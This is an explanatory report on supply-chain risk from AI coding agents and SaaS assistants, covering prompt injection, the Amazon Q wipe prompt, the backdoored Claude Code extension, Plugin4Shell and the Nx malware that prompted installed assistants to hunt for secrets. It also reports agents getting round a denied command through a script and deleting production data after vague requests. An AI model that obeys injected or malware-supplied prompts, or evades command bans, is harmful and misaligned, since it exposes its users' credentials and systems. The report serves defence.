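# Supply-chain risk from outside AI coding assistants and AI-enabled SaaS platforms

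## How outside AI tools gain access to an organisation's systems

A company's software supply chain is everything it runs but did not write: libraries, build services, code editors and their add-ons, and the platforms that hold its business data. Supply-chain risk is the risk that a fault or break-in at one supplier spreads to the customers who rely on it. Since about 2025, the chain has also included a new kind of AI tool that can take actions. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are AI assistants that read files, edit code and run commands rather than only suggesting text. Many SaaS platforms (software that a vendor runs on its own servers and customers use over the internet) now include assistants that read a customer's mail, documents or sales records and act on them.

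*AI coding tools exploded in 2025* (Lazzaro, 2025) cites a Stack Overflow survey of 49,000 developers, in which 51% reported using AI coding tools daily. That figure includes tools that only suggest text, so daily use of agents is lower.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, a vendor wraps the model in an ordinary program, which engineers call the harness or scaffolding, and the program does the acting. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, defines an agent system in much the same terms: at least one generative AI model, plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the two halves work together in Codex:

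1. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the tools on offer, a description of the working environment and the user's request.
2. The model answers either with a final message or with a request for a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs.
3. The program executes the call and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The model receives the longer prompt and answers again. The loop ends when an answer contains no tool call.

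Anthropic's developer documentation page *Agent loop* describes an agent that makes five tool calls in response to a one-sentence request to fix some failing tests. The agent first runs the test suite and gets three failures. It then opens two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that they pass.

This loop matters for security because the agent's next action depends on text that its last action brought in, and some of that text comes from strangers. The text also stays in the prompt between turns, so a line from a file that the agent opened at the start can still influence a command it proposes forty steps later. When the prompt nears its maximum length, the program replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive, so the agent could lose a caution that the user gave at the start.

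After the model requests a call, the surrounding program can refuse to execute it, using a fixed rule that no wording in the prompt can change.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is text placed where an AI system will read it and written so that the system treats it as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) gives the example of a recruiter whose AI system scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV that tells the system to approve it. The injection is "indirect" because the candidate has no access to the system.

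Developers have largely fixed a similar weakness in older software. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Developers learned to send the command and the user's input separately, so that the database can never interpret the input as a command. David C argues that no such fix exists for language models, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from its whole prompt, without separating instructions from data.

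Vendors try to label where each part of a prompt comes from. In Codex, every item in the initial prompt has one of four roles, ranked from highest to lowest: system, developer, user and assistant. However, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify the speaker largely by how a text sounds, and that this tends to outweigh the label when the two conflict.

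Current models refuse many crude prompt injections, and David C accepts that training and clearer marking of outside text lower the odds of a successful attack, but he argues that the risk will not fall to zero. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can trick it into misusing the access it has been given. The damage to plan for is therefore whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several US universities among others, goes further and proposes that designers treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce every security rule outside it. The paper's claim that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model is, in its own words, a conjecture, but it rests on a long record of broken defences, and a buyer has little reason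 to assume it is wrong.

### What the tool can reach

An agent that falls for a prompt injection can take a harmful action, whereas a chatbot would produce a bad answer, and the severity depends on what the agent can access. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists what its agent can access: the project's files, the state of its version history, any extensions the user has connected, and "any command you could run" in the terminal, which covers most of the other items. A developer's laptop usually holds keys to cloud accounts, a login to the code repository and perhaps a connection to the company's internal network. As Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) point out in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, an agent on that laptop has the same access permissions as its user, so it can find those secrets and use them. The operating system has no basis for blocking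 the agent's commands, since they come from the developer's own account.

Buyers rarely discuss how much access a commercial agent gives its vendor. According to Vyskočil and colleagues, the vendor can read the prompts and files that pass through the agent, and can execute commands on the customer's machine because the tool calls come from the vendor's model. The only way they see to avoid this is for customers to host a model themselves.

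Agents can also run without a developer present. Claude Code, for example, can run inside a build pipeline (also called CI/CD), the series of automated steps that test, package and publish software. Anthropic's documentation reserves the setting that skips approval prompts (requests for the user's consent before an action) for pipelines, containers and other isolated environments. This isolation protects the developer's laptop, but if the pipeline holds the key for publishing releases, an agent there could affect the company's customers more directly than one on a laptop.

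Outside AI tools can also gain access through MCP servers, connectors that give an AI system tools or data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. For example, a server might link an agent to a ticket tracker or a database. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex, a restricted environment that limits what a process can reach, covers only Codex's own command tool, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. An MCP server can also change the list of tools it offers during a session, so the agent's tools may later differ from those the customer approved.

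A SaaS assistant usually connects to an organisation's systems with an access token, without running on the user's laptop. The token is a digital key that lets one program act in another on a user's behalf, often without a fresh login, and it is usually granted through the OAuth standard. An employee or administrator clicks "allow" on a consent screen, the mail or sales platform issues a token for a stated range of actions, and the AI vendor stores the token on its own servers. The vendor's software can then read or write within that range, typically until the token expires or someone revokes it. The password and second login factor protect the consent step, but they don't stop a thief who later copies the token from using it. A vendor with a thousand customers may store tokens for all of them in one place.

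*Owner-Harm* (2026), a paper on the damage AI agents do to the people who deploy them, lists leaks of such credentials (API keys, OAuth tokens, session cookies, passwords) first among the harms. Its real-world example is from August 2024, when the security firm PromptArmor reported that an injected prompt could make the AI assistant in Slack, a messaging platform, disclose tokens from private channels.

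### Four routes to harm

An outside AI tool can go wrong in four ways, which differ in where the bad order comes from.

The first way in is through an altered tool. Someone changes the product or one of its parts, and customers install the change along with an ordinary update. The change can come through the vendor's own release, a package registry (a public store, such as npm or PyPI, from which developers install software components) or an extension marketplace (a store of add-ons for a code editor or an AI assistant). *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), a study of an open-source agent, observes that add-ons inherit the privileges of the agent that runs them. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a scan of 3,984 "skills", files of instructions that users download to teach an agent a task. The security firm Snyk found critical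 problems in 13.4% of them. Snyk sells protection against such problems, so its judgement of what counts as critical deserves some caution. Publishing a skill takes only a text file and a week-old GitHub account.

Misleading content can make a tool act harmfully even when the tool is exactly what the vendor shipped. A coding agent may read such content in source files, project settings, web pages, chat messages or data from an MCP server; Liu and colleagues mention one product in which a file's name was enough. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, issued the guidance jointly with the Australian agency and four others.

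Someone with a valid login, whether stolen or their own, can misuse an AI agent without tricking the model or causing any part of the system to malfunction. The agent does as they ask. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a company-wide assistant that holds its own credentials for source code and internal services. An employee with no right to open a certain repository can ask the assistant to fetch it. Anyone who takes over that employee's account can do the same, so a stolen login gives access to more than it would without the assistant.

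Harm can also occur without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned in August that ambiguous instructions, over-optimisation and poorly enforced boundaries can lead agents to take unsafe actions. *Owner-Harm* describes a pattern in which an agent with wide access to a file system receives a vague request to clean up and deletes production data. Agents' persistence, which users who want working code will usually welcome, makes this worse. Anthropic's documentation notes that Claude typically tries a different approach when the program denies a tool call, and Vyskočil and colleagues mention reports of agents that got round a ban on one command by using a script to perform the same function.

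NIST divides the risks differently, into attacks through hostile data, models with planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that do damage anyway. Its scheme leaves out the misused account because the notice excludes both the risks that agents share with other software and the use of agents for cyberattacks. For a customer deciding what to buy and what to permit, the account matters as much as the model. The routes also need different defences, since a signature proving that a release came from the vendor helps against an altered tool but not against a hostile email. Limits on what the agent can reach help in all four cases, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly calls for a system to block a prohibited action whether the cause is manipulation, model error or a misaligned goal.

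### Blast radius

The blast radius of a compromise or mistake is the set of systems, data and organisations it can reach. A simple model gives a first estimate of the number of systems:

systems reached = N × p × r

Here N is the number of installations exposed to the bad instruction, p is the share of them that carry it out, and r is the number of systems each of those can reach. In an invented example, a poisoned update goes to 1,000 installations, one in five acts on it, and each of those has working credentials for five systems. The estimate is 1,000 × 0.2 × 5 = 1,000 systems. If the vendor halves p by training its model to better resist such instructions, the estimate drops to 500. If customers instead limit each installation's credentials to a single system, it drops to 200.

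Halving r would also give 500, but the customer has firmer control over r than over p. The share p depends on the model, the user's settings and the attacker's skill with words, and nobody knows it in advance. The customer can set and verify r on an ordinary working day. With r at 1, the total would be no higher than in the starting case even if all 1,000 installations obeyed the instruction.

*CARI* (2026) reports experiments in which ten coding agents, each working for a different developer, use the same malicious backend service. It defines blast radius as the fraction of those agents that the service compromises, which is the same quantity as p. This fraction does not include what a compromised agent can go on to reach, so it is not comparable with a count of systems.

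### One supplier, many customers

N × p × r is an average, so it doesn't show how many companies a shared supplier can expose at once. Suppose 100 companies each face a 2% chance of a breach through an AI tool in a given year. The average is two breached companies a year, whether they all use the same supplier or each has its own and the failures are independent. But if they share a supplier and it fails, all 100 are breached together.

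| | 100 independent suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of companies hit | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that none is hit | 13% | 98% |
| Chance that ten or more are hit | about 0.003% | 2% |
| Chance that all 100 are hit | practically zero | 2% |

A company that looks only at its own 2% sees no difference between the two columns. The difference matters to those who must deal with many victims at once: the vendor, the firms that clean up after breaches, and anyone who buys from several of the 100. The right-hand column also has fewer years with incidents. Most years have none, and a clean record is little help in estimating how bad an incident would be.

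Real suppliers fall between the two columns. A hundred different assistants may run on the same underlying model or install the same package, which makes them less independent than they appear. The 2% risk may also differ between the columns. A large vendor may have better security than a hundred small ones, and it can withdraw a bad release for all its customers at once. If its risk were 0.5%, the average would fall to half a company a year, but a compromise would still affect all 100 companies.

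The blast-radius formula is even cruder. It counts a system twice when two installations can both reach it, and it gives a test server the same weight as a payroll database. It treats p and r as unrelated, although a user who lets an agent run without approval prompts may well be the same user who gave it broad credentials. It also leaves out time, although N grows for as long as a bad release stays available and a stolen token works until someone revokes it. The largest omission is onward spread. If the attacker can reach a build pipeline that publishes software, they can send out a new release, and the calculation starts again with a different and possibly much larger N.

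## Altered releases of an assistant: Amazon Q in 2025 and the Claude Code extension in 2026

In July 2025 an outsider got a destructive change into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with nearly one million installs. It is an extension for Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. Fifteen months later, altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension appeared in the marketplace of Cursor, another code editor. Developers had good reason to trust both products. In both cases, mistakes in the attacker's code prevented most of the harm.

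### How the change got into Amazon Q

Amazon keeps the extension's source code in a public GitHub repository. Anyone can read the code and propose changes, but only someone with write access can add them. On 13 July 2025 the attacker added malicious code. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, explained how in its bulletin *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The settings for CodeBuild, the Amazon service that builds the extension, contained a GitHub access token with broader permissions than it should have had. The attacker used the token to commit the code, and the build pipeline automatically included it in version 1.84.0, released on 17 July.

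A job that compiles and tests code usually needs only to read the repository, and with a read-only token the attacker could not have changed anything. AWS doesn't explain in its bulletin how the attacker got the token. Nobody stopped the change in the four days before the release. A provenance record (a signed statement linking a package to its source code and pipeline) would not have flagged the release, because version 1.84.0 did come from Amazon's repository and pipeline. Attackers also reached users of Cline, another coding agent, through an altered package, in an attack that began with the title of a bug report.

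The new code was short. According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), it added a function that started Amazon Q's command-line agent and gave it a prompt to produce commands that would wipe the machine and the user's cloud resources. The agent was supposed to work out the commands on each victim's machine, so the attacker did not have to write a wiping program.

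By 23 July, about six days after the bad release, AWS had revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code, withdrawn 1.84.0 and released a clean version, 1.85.0. Withdrawing a version does not remove it from machines that already have it, so AWS also told customers to stop using every installed copy of 1.84.0, including copies that other developers had adapted. The figure of nearly one million covers all installs of the extension. The N in the blast-radius formula is the smaller number that had updated to 1.84.0, which AWS does not give.

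### Three claims about the damage

Amazon says no customer resources were affected. The attacker told 404 Media, the news site whose story JFrog drew on, that the payload was deliberately defective. Analysts attribute the failure to a syntax error. These claims are compatible, but the evidence for them varies widely in quality.

The syntax error is the best-supported explanation. *CVE-2025-8217 Information* (2025), which reproduces the public vulnerability record, describes code that runs when VS Code launches the extension but fails when it tries to call the command-line agent, so the destructive prompt never reached a model. By this account, some of the attacker's code did run on customers' machines. AWS gives the same cause but describes the result more favourably, saying the malicious code "was unsuccessful in executing". Anyone with a copy of version 1.84.0 can check the code, and AWS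 published the file's digital fingerprint so that people can identify it.

Amazon's claim about customers largely follows from the error, since an agent that never received the prompt could not act on it. Customers still had reason to read the company's early statements carefully. In the first version of the bulletin, AWS wrote that someone had "attempted" a code modification and that end users were not affected. Two days later, the company acknowledged that it had distributed the malicious code with the extension. Nudge Security, a security vendor, repeats the claim with a necessary qualification, that customer resources were not affected beyond the inclusion of the compromised version.

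No one can check the attacker's claim about intent from the code, because a deliberate syntax error looks the same as a careless one. The claim also matters little to a defender, because neither Amazon's controls nor the customers' stopped the prompt, and an attacker who had tested the code could have fixed the error before release.

It is also unclear how much damage a working version would have done. The function needed the command-line agent to be present on the machine, and the model might have refused to wipe the machine. A coding mistake kept p, the share of installations that carry out a bad instruction, at zero in July 2025, so the incident provides almost no evidence of what p would be without that mistake.

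### The altered Claude Code extension

Cursor is an AI code editor based on VS Code. Its users can install Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as an extension. In a *Security notice* dated 29 October 2026, Cursor reported that its marketplace had offered a maliciously modified version of the extension for just over 11 hours that day, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Anthropic had not developed the modified version, numbered 2.1.313. Cursor said that at most 5,000 users were affected.

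Cursor revised the notice the next morning. The Japanese edition of the revised notice, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, adds a second altered version, 2.1.312, and states that the incident affected only the Windows and macOS packages. Some later reports present Cursor's upper limit of 5,000 as a count. For example, Punto Informatico's *Estensione Claude Code di Cursor installa backdoor SSH* reports that the extension infected about 5,000 users.

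The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, before the user had typed anything to Claude. It collected the machine's name, the username, the operating system, folder paths, the public internet address and the email address set in Git, the version-control program. It also collected the names of environment variables, settings that programs read when they run and that often hold passwords or keys. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* reports an analysis by Phorion, a macOS security firm, which found that the code sent up to 40 names that looked like credentials, but not their values. The attacker could still have used the names to identify which machines held cloud keys and were worth accessing first.

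The attacker planned to log in to the affected computer through SSH, a standard method of remote login. The extension added the attacker's key to the list of keys the computer accepts, tried to switch on the SSH service, and opened a connection to the attacker's server that the attacker could use to reach the computer. It also installed scripts that retried the connection about once a minute and restarted after a reboot.

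On most machines the login would have failed because the SSH service was off and the extension usually lacked the administrator rights needed to turn it on. The code also had bugs. Phorion found that on a Mac, it checked whether remote login was off, got an error because it lacked administrator rights, and skipped the step that would have turned the service on. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, estensione falsa su Cursor installava backdoor SSH* reports that on Windows, the code sent the setup commands through a Unix program that a standard Windows installation does not have.

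Cursor concludes that the attacker could not have logged in to machines where this step failed. That is reasonable for machines where remote login (SSH) was off and stayed off. But Phorion's chief executive, Calum Hall, points out that the backdoor was ready to use on any Mac where remote login was already on or the user later turned it on. Some developers use remote login for work, so the 5,000 machines probably included a few of these.

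### Cursor's response

Cursor removed the altered extension, blocked further distribution and then shut down its whole VS Code extension marketplace. It audited access, found no tampering with other extensions, replaced its keys and rebuilt the marketplace before reopening it. It also got the attacker's cloud provider to take the attacker's server offline, which cut off the tunnel and the stream of data from infected machines. Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026) gave affected users a public warning the following day.

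Uninstalling the extension leaves the attacker's key and the startup scripts on the machine, so Cursor published a check for the key, along with cleanup scripts for the rest. It advised affected users to isolate machines that showed signs of infection, consider rebuilding them, and use a different, trusted computer to replace every credential those machines could reach. Cursor recommended replacing the credentials because, although the code itself had collected little, an attacker who got in through the backdoor could have taken them later.

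A company that checks only the installed version on its laptops could also miss an infection, because the clean release (2.1.314, according to Punto Informatico) may already have replaced the altered one. Menow's *Claude Code*, a French report on the incident, suggests that the company's deployment history may be more useful than the current version number.

### Whether Open VSX also carried the file

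Early reports disagreed about where the altered extension came from. Phorion initially said it was on Open VSX, a public extension registry run by the Eclipse Foundation. According to COINTURK's *Claude Code eklentisindeki arka kapı geliştiriciler için risk oluşturdu*, a second research group, OpenSourceMalware, reported on 30 October that it had confirmed the malicious code there but could not tell how it got in. Cursor named only its own marketplace. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, another security company, disputed the Open VSX claim the same day.

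The evidence now suggests that the extension was listed only in Cursor's marketplace. Menow reports that Phorion revised its analysis on 31 October to correct the name of the store, which is strong evidence because the firm was withdrawing its own finding. Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026), which examined registry records and the initial claims, also names Cursor's marketplace in its title. Open VSX had been the default source for Cursor's marketplace since June 2025, as SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* explains, so researchers could easily mistake a listing in one for a listing in the other.

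The correction matters to users of other editors that rely on Open VSX, such as Windsurf, because an altered file there could have reached them too.

Other distribution channels appear to have been unaffected. Microsoft analyzed the code in *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). According to a Japanese summary, Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026), Microsoft confirmed the planted key, the tunnel and the startup scripts, and found no malicious package in its own marketplace or on npm. Anthropic told Microsoft that its own systems had not been breached.

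Cursor did not at first explain how the attacker got into its marketplace. On 14 November, Windows Forum's *Cursor Links Claude Code Extension Attack to Fireworks AI Breach* (2026) reported that the company had linked the attack to a breach at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, and that the altered versions were cached (stored) copies. This account is second-hand, but if it is right, it would explain how the original on Open VSX could be clean while Cursor's copy was not. It would also mean that the attack began at a supplier that Cursor's users could not see.

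### An instruction to the AI and an ordinary backdoor

The Amazon Q payload was a request to an AI agent, while the October payload was conventional malware that did not involve Claude. The attacker needed only the extension's name, which gave developers a reason to install it, and its place in the editor, where it ran with the user's access to files and programs.

The October attacker had to write separate steps for Windows and macOS and got both wrong. A working agent that meets such an error can read the message and try another command, so a single paragraph of instructions might succeed on machines its author knows nothing about. But the model may also refuse, misunderstand, or do something different on every machine. Malware does not refuse or misinterpret instructions, and once its author has fixed the bugs, it does the same thing everywhere.

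Security controls that act on the agent therefore have a chance against one payload and none against the other:

| Safeguard | Amazon Q 1.84.0 | Altered Claude Code extension |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the publisher's name | No help, because Amazon was the publisher | No help, because the listing was the official one |
| The model's refusal of harmful requests | Might have stopped the wipe | No help, because the code did not use the model |
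| Approval prompts in the agent | Useful only if the altered code left them on | No help |
| Narrow cloud credentials on the machine | Would have limited the damage in the cloud | Would have limited what an intruder could use |
| Uninstalling the extension | Removes the malicious code | Leaves the planted key and scripts in place |

Customers should not count on an approval prompt appearing when an extension has been altered. In the Amazon case, the altered extension started the agent itself, and a program that starts an agent can often choose its settings, including whether the agent asks the user for consent.

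Narrow credentials help in both cases, as they do on all four routes to harm. A provenance check could have caught only the October file. Anthropic had not built that file, so it could not have carried a valid record of coming from Anthropic's pipeline.

Sharma instead concludes from the October case that companies should monitor what extensions do. "Checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real," he told Help Net Security, and he argues that a coding extension that plants SSH keys ought to trigger an alarm within seconds. The behaviour is unusual enough to detect, but Cursor's marketplace went on offering the altered extension for 11 hours, and an alarm on one company's laptops protects other customers only if someone reports it to the store.

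### Marketplaces as a shared point of failure

Companies that use the same extension marketplace share a risk, like the 100 companies that share one supplier. Cursor's users all took extensions from the same store, even though they did not all share an employer, cloud provider or AI model. Updates increase the exposure, because an extension that was safe when installed can become malicious without any new decision by the user. Sharma notes that agents and automatic updates increasingly handle installation.

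There are also fewer extension stores than editors. Microsoft's terms restrict its marketplace to its own products, so makers of other editors based on VS Code, including Cursor and Windsurf, have turned to Open VSX. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* describes a resulting weakness. Several AI editors had inherited VS Code's list of recommended extensions but fetched extensions from Open VSX, where the same names did not necessarily belong to the same publishers. The Eclipse Foundation verified the names Koi reported and tightened the registry's security, which protected users of all those editors even though some of the editors' makers had not responded. Koi sells a product that screens extensions, so "millions" is best read as the number of people exposed to the weakness, not the number an attacker would have reached.

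Most malicious extensions are impostors, which attackers can publish without breaking into anything. The Hacker News' *Fake Moltbot AI Coding Assistant on VS Code Marketplace Drops Malware* (2026) describes one that appeared on Microsoft's marketplace on 27 January 2026. Its publisher presented it as a coding assistant from Moltbot, a popular open-source AI agent, but it installed a remote desktop program under the attacker's control. Moltbot had no VS Code extension, so a developer could have avoided the fake by checking the project's site.

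Search rankings can make fake extensions harder to avoid. SC Media reports that in 2025 a Cursor user lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a fake extension for the Solidity programming language from Open VSX. The security company Kaspersky found the fake fourth in the search results and the genuine extension eighth, although the genuine one had more downloads (61,000 against 54,000). The fake may have ranked higher because it had been updated more recently. After Open VSX removed it, another version appeared with a publisher name that looked identical to the real one in Cursor's font.

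Checking the name, publisher and download count therefore helps against many fakes, but Amazon Q 1.84.0 would have passed all of those checks. A company that waited a day before installing updates would have avoided the October file but still installed 1.84.0, which was available for nearly a week. JetBrains, which makes another family of code editors, concedes that "no universal, bulletproof solution exists" for running outside plugins, and recommends that developers who use AI agents get those agents from a registry built on an open standard.

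The operator of a central store can also stop distribution for everyone, as Cursor did within a day, but the machines that already had the altered extension still needed cleaning one at a time.

### Plugin4Shell

Customers can try to avoid trusting later changes to a plugin by "pinning" it, which means reviewing one version and setting the agent to install only that exact version. In September 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw they called Plugin4Shell that made pinning unreliable in the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI.

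The flaw comes from how Git names commits and branches. A commit is a saved state of the code, and Git computes its identifier from the contents, so different code gets a different identifier. A branch is a label that the repository's owner can name freely and move to new code at any time. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) explains that an owner could name a branch after the pinned commit's identifier, and the agents would then fetch the branch. The customer's settings still showed the reviewed version while the agent installed different code. The agent should have checked after the download that the code's identifier matched the pin, but did not.

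The attacker has to control the plugin's repository, which rules out most strangers. But pinning is meant for this case, where a trusted author turns hostile or loses their account to someone else. The customer may have reviewed the plugin carefully months earlier and have no reason to look again.

*2 Shell 2 Furious*, a satirical timeline of security flaws with "shell" in their names, dates the disclosure of Plugin4Shell to 17 September and describes the flaw as "zero-click", meaning it needs no action from the victim. The timeline gives no number from the public CVE catalogue for Plugin4Shell, although most of the other flaws it lists have one. If Plugin4Shell has no CVE number, tools that search a company's software for catalogued vulnerabilities could miss it.

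The fixed releases appear to be Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0. In early October, Digital Matters was still warning that the fixes were incomplete. Meanwhile, a company that depends on a pinned plugin can keep the reviewed copy in its own repository, where the plugin's author cannot create a branch.

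## Nx: malware that gave orders to assistants already installed

On 26 August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, an open-source tool for building JavaScript projects, on npm. The malware stole developers' keys with ordinary code. It also started any of three AI assistants it found on the machine (Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q) and told them to look for sensitive files. The assistants were genuine and unaltered. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) calls it one of the first documented supply-chain attacks of this kind.

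The Nx malware's prompts reached models on hundreds of machines, whereas the destructive prompt in Amazon Q 1.84.0 never reached one. The malware posted its results publicly, so researchers could measure how well the method worked.

### How the malicious versions reached developers

OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reproduces the Nx team's advisory. On 21 August the team added a pipeline job that checked the titles of pull requests (proposed code changes), but the job could run commands placed in a title. Someone pointed this out on X that night, and the team removed the job from the main branch the next day, but it remained in older branches. On 24 August the attacker opened a pull request against one of those branches, gained a GitHub token that could write to the repository, and used it to make the publishing pipeline send out the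 team's npm token.

The attacker could use the npm token to publish without going through Nx's pipeline, so the malicious versions lacked the provenance records that recent Nx releases carried. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account of the incident for Nx, explains that the missing records helped the team recognise the fakes, but npm installs packages whether or not they have a record. Nx has since replaced its publishing tokens with a direct link between its pipeline and npm, and a person must now approve each release.

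Reports put the exposure at four or five hours. npm removed the main packages after 4 hours and 12 minutes. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, gives 5 hours and 20 minutes, counting until the team cut off the attacker's publishing access. Two minor packages stayed available for nearly 12 hours.

Some victims did not use Nx in any project but had Nx Console, a VS Code extension. Whenever the editor opened, the extension installed the latest version of Nx just to check its version number. Installing the package ran the malware, so these people triggered it by opening the editor.

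### What the malware asked for

On macOS and Linux machines, the malware itself collected environment variables and the developer's GitHub and npm tokens. It then started each assistant with approval prompts switched off and asked it to list files likely to hold secrets. The malware collected the listed files and uploaded everything to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account. The attacker didn't need a server to receive the data, but anyone else could read it too.

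The malware supplied its prompt where a user would normally type a request, so the prompt looked like the user's own. Vendors label outside text as untrusted to resist prompt injection, but that would not have helped here. Only the content of the request could have indicated an attack.

The attacker rewrote that request several times in about two hours. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, describes three versions. One listed cryptocurrency wallet names, another presented the search as an authorised security test, and the last resembled a routine request to find configuration files. The mention of a security test led to refusals.

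### How much the assistants contributed

Wiz collected the published data of more than 1,000 victims. About half had at least one of the three assistants installed, most often Claude. Around 15% had Gemini and 5% had Amazon Q.

Many attempts failed before reaching the model because the user had run out of credit, the login did not work or a connector was misconfigured. In some cases Claude Code required the user to approve the setting that turns approvals off. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests that reached it, Amazon Q (which uses Claude models) behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often. Almost a quarter of the Gemini attempts failed because the tool could only read the project folder by default, a limit that rewording the prompt could not remove.

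Many of the searches that did run covered only the folder where Nx was installed and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. Wiz concludes that the AI step succeeded in under a quarter of cases, but does not say whether that is a share of all victims or only of those with an assistant.

GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked credentials, made a separate count with a clearer denominator. It found an assistant on 33% of the affected systems. The malware targeted assistants on 366 systems, and 95 of these systems produced the requested list, which is 26% of the systems with an assistant and about 9% of all affected systems. These are early real-world estimates of p, the share of installations that carry out a bad instruction, although the lists did not necessarily contain anything valuable.

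Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets in the about 20,000 files that the AI step helped to steal, compared with more than 2,000 in the leak as a whole. Wiz's sample covers roughly 60% of the known victims, but even after adjusting for that, the assistants contributed less than a tenth of the total. Most of the secrets they found were keys to AI services and cloud platforms. Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency through the files.

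McCarty (2025), in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, tested the prompts and also found them "not very effective". These results are for the assistants available in August 2025. A more capable agent would probably search better, and it could refuse more or less often.

### Reconciling the counts

The two companies that examined the leaked data arrived at different totals:

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
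|---|---|---|
| Victims of the first leak | over 1,700 users | 1,079 repositories with secrets |
| Distinct secrets in the first leak | over 2,000 | 2,349 |
| Victims with an assistant | about 50% | 33% |
| Private repositories later made public | over 6,700 | 10,767 |

GitGuardian counted 1,079 repositories over about 15 hours on 27 August, leaving out those in which it found no secret. Wiz counted later, and counted users rather than repositories. The two companies' totals for secrets are close, but only about half of GitGuardian's 2,349 still worked when it checked them. Neither company explains why they report different shares with an assistant installed. The difference may come from their samples or from what each counted as installed.

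Counts of the private repositories made public also depend on when they were taken. Wiz's first report, *s1ngularity* (2025), gave 190 affected accounts and 3,000 repositories on 28 August, and over 400 accounts a day later. Wiz's final figures were at least 480 accounts and over 6,700 repositories. GitGuardian's higher count is probably more complete because it used GitHub's record of events, which shows when a repository becomes public even if GitHub deletes it soon afterwards.

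All these figures exclude machines where the malware ran but could not upload anything, for example because the developer had not logged in to GitHub's command-line tool. Nobody knows how many there were. Nx's weekly downloads, which the sources put at between 4 and 6 million, are a poor guide to the number because many projects would have kept installing an older version. Spread evenly over the week, downloads of all versions would come to between 100,000 and 150,000 in the four hours.

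### From stolen tokens to private code

GitHub began hiding the repositories of stolen data on the morning of 27 August, but this did not cancel the tokens inside them. Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked a day later, and on 28 August an attacker used such tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Two-thirds of the 480 affected accounts belonged to organisations, one of which had more than 700 repositories exposed.

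GitGuardian counted 82,901 secrets in the private code. Of these, 11,168 were valid, about ten times as many valid secrets as it had found in the first leak. On 31 August, two compromised accounts published at least 500 more repositories, all from a single organisation.

Almost 80% of the GitHub tokens were still valid on the evening of 29 August. The share fell to about 5% after GitHub revoked them in bulk. Many employers could not have acted sooner because they did not know about the attack. The stolen data appeared in developers' own accounts, outside company logs, and most of the roughly 50 organisations that Wiz contacted first learned of the attack from Wiz.

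### One company's cloud account

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) traces the attack on one company further. An employee opened a code editor with the Nx Console extension, which installed the malicious package. The malware stole the employee's GitHub token and published it, and later that day someone used it to access the company's GitHub account.

Two days after the infection, a group that Google calls UNC6426 searched the company's build pipelines for secrets and found the credentials of a service account, a login meant for programs. A day later, the group used that account to obtain temporary keys to the company's production systems on AWS. A trust link between GitHub and AWS issued such keys to pipeline jobs so that the company did not have to store permanent ones. The keys gave access to a deployment role that could create new roles, and UNC6426 used it to create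 an administrator role. Google says the group went from the stolen token to full control in less than 72 hours.

The group then copied stored files, shut down production servers and databases, and made all the company's internal repositories public. It renamed them in the same pattern as the repositories exposed on 28 August, so Wiz's 480 accounts may include this company's. The company detected the intrusion three days after the infection and quickly removed the group's access, but by then the group had destroyed production systems.

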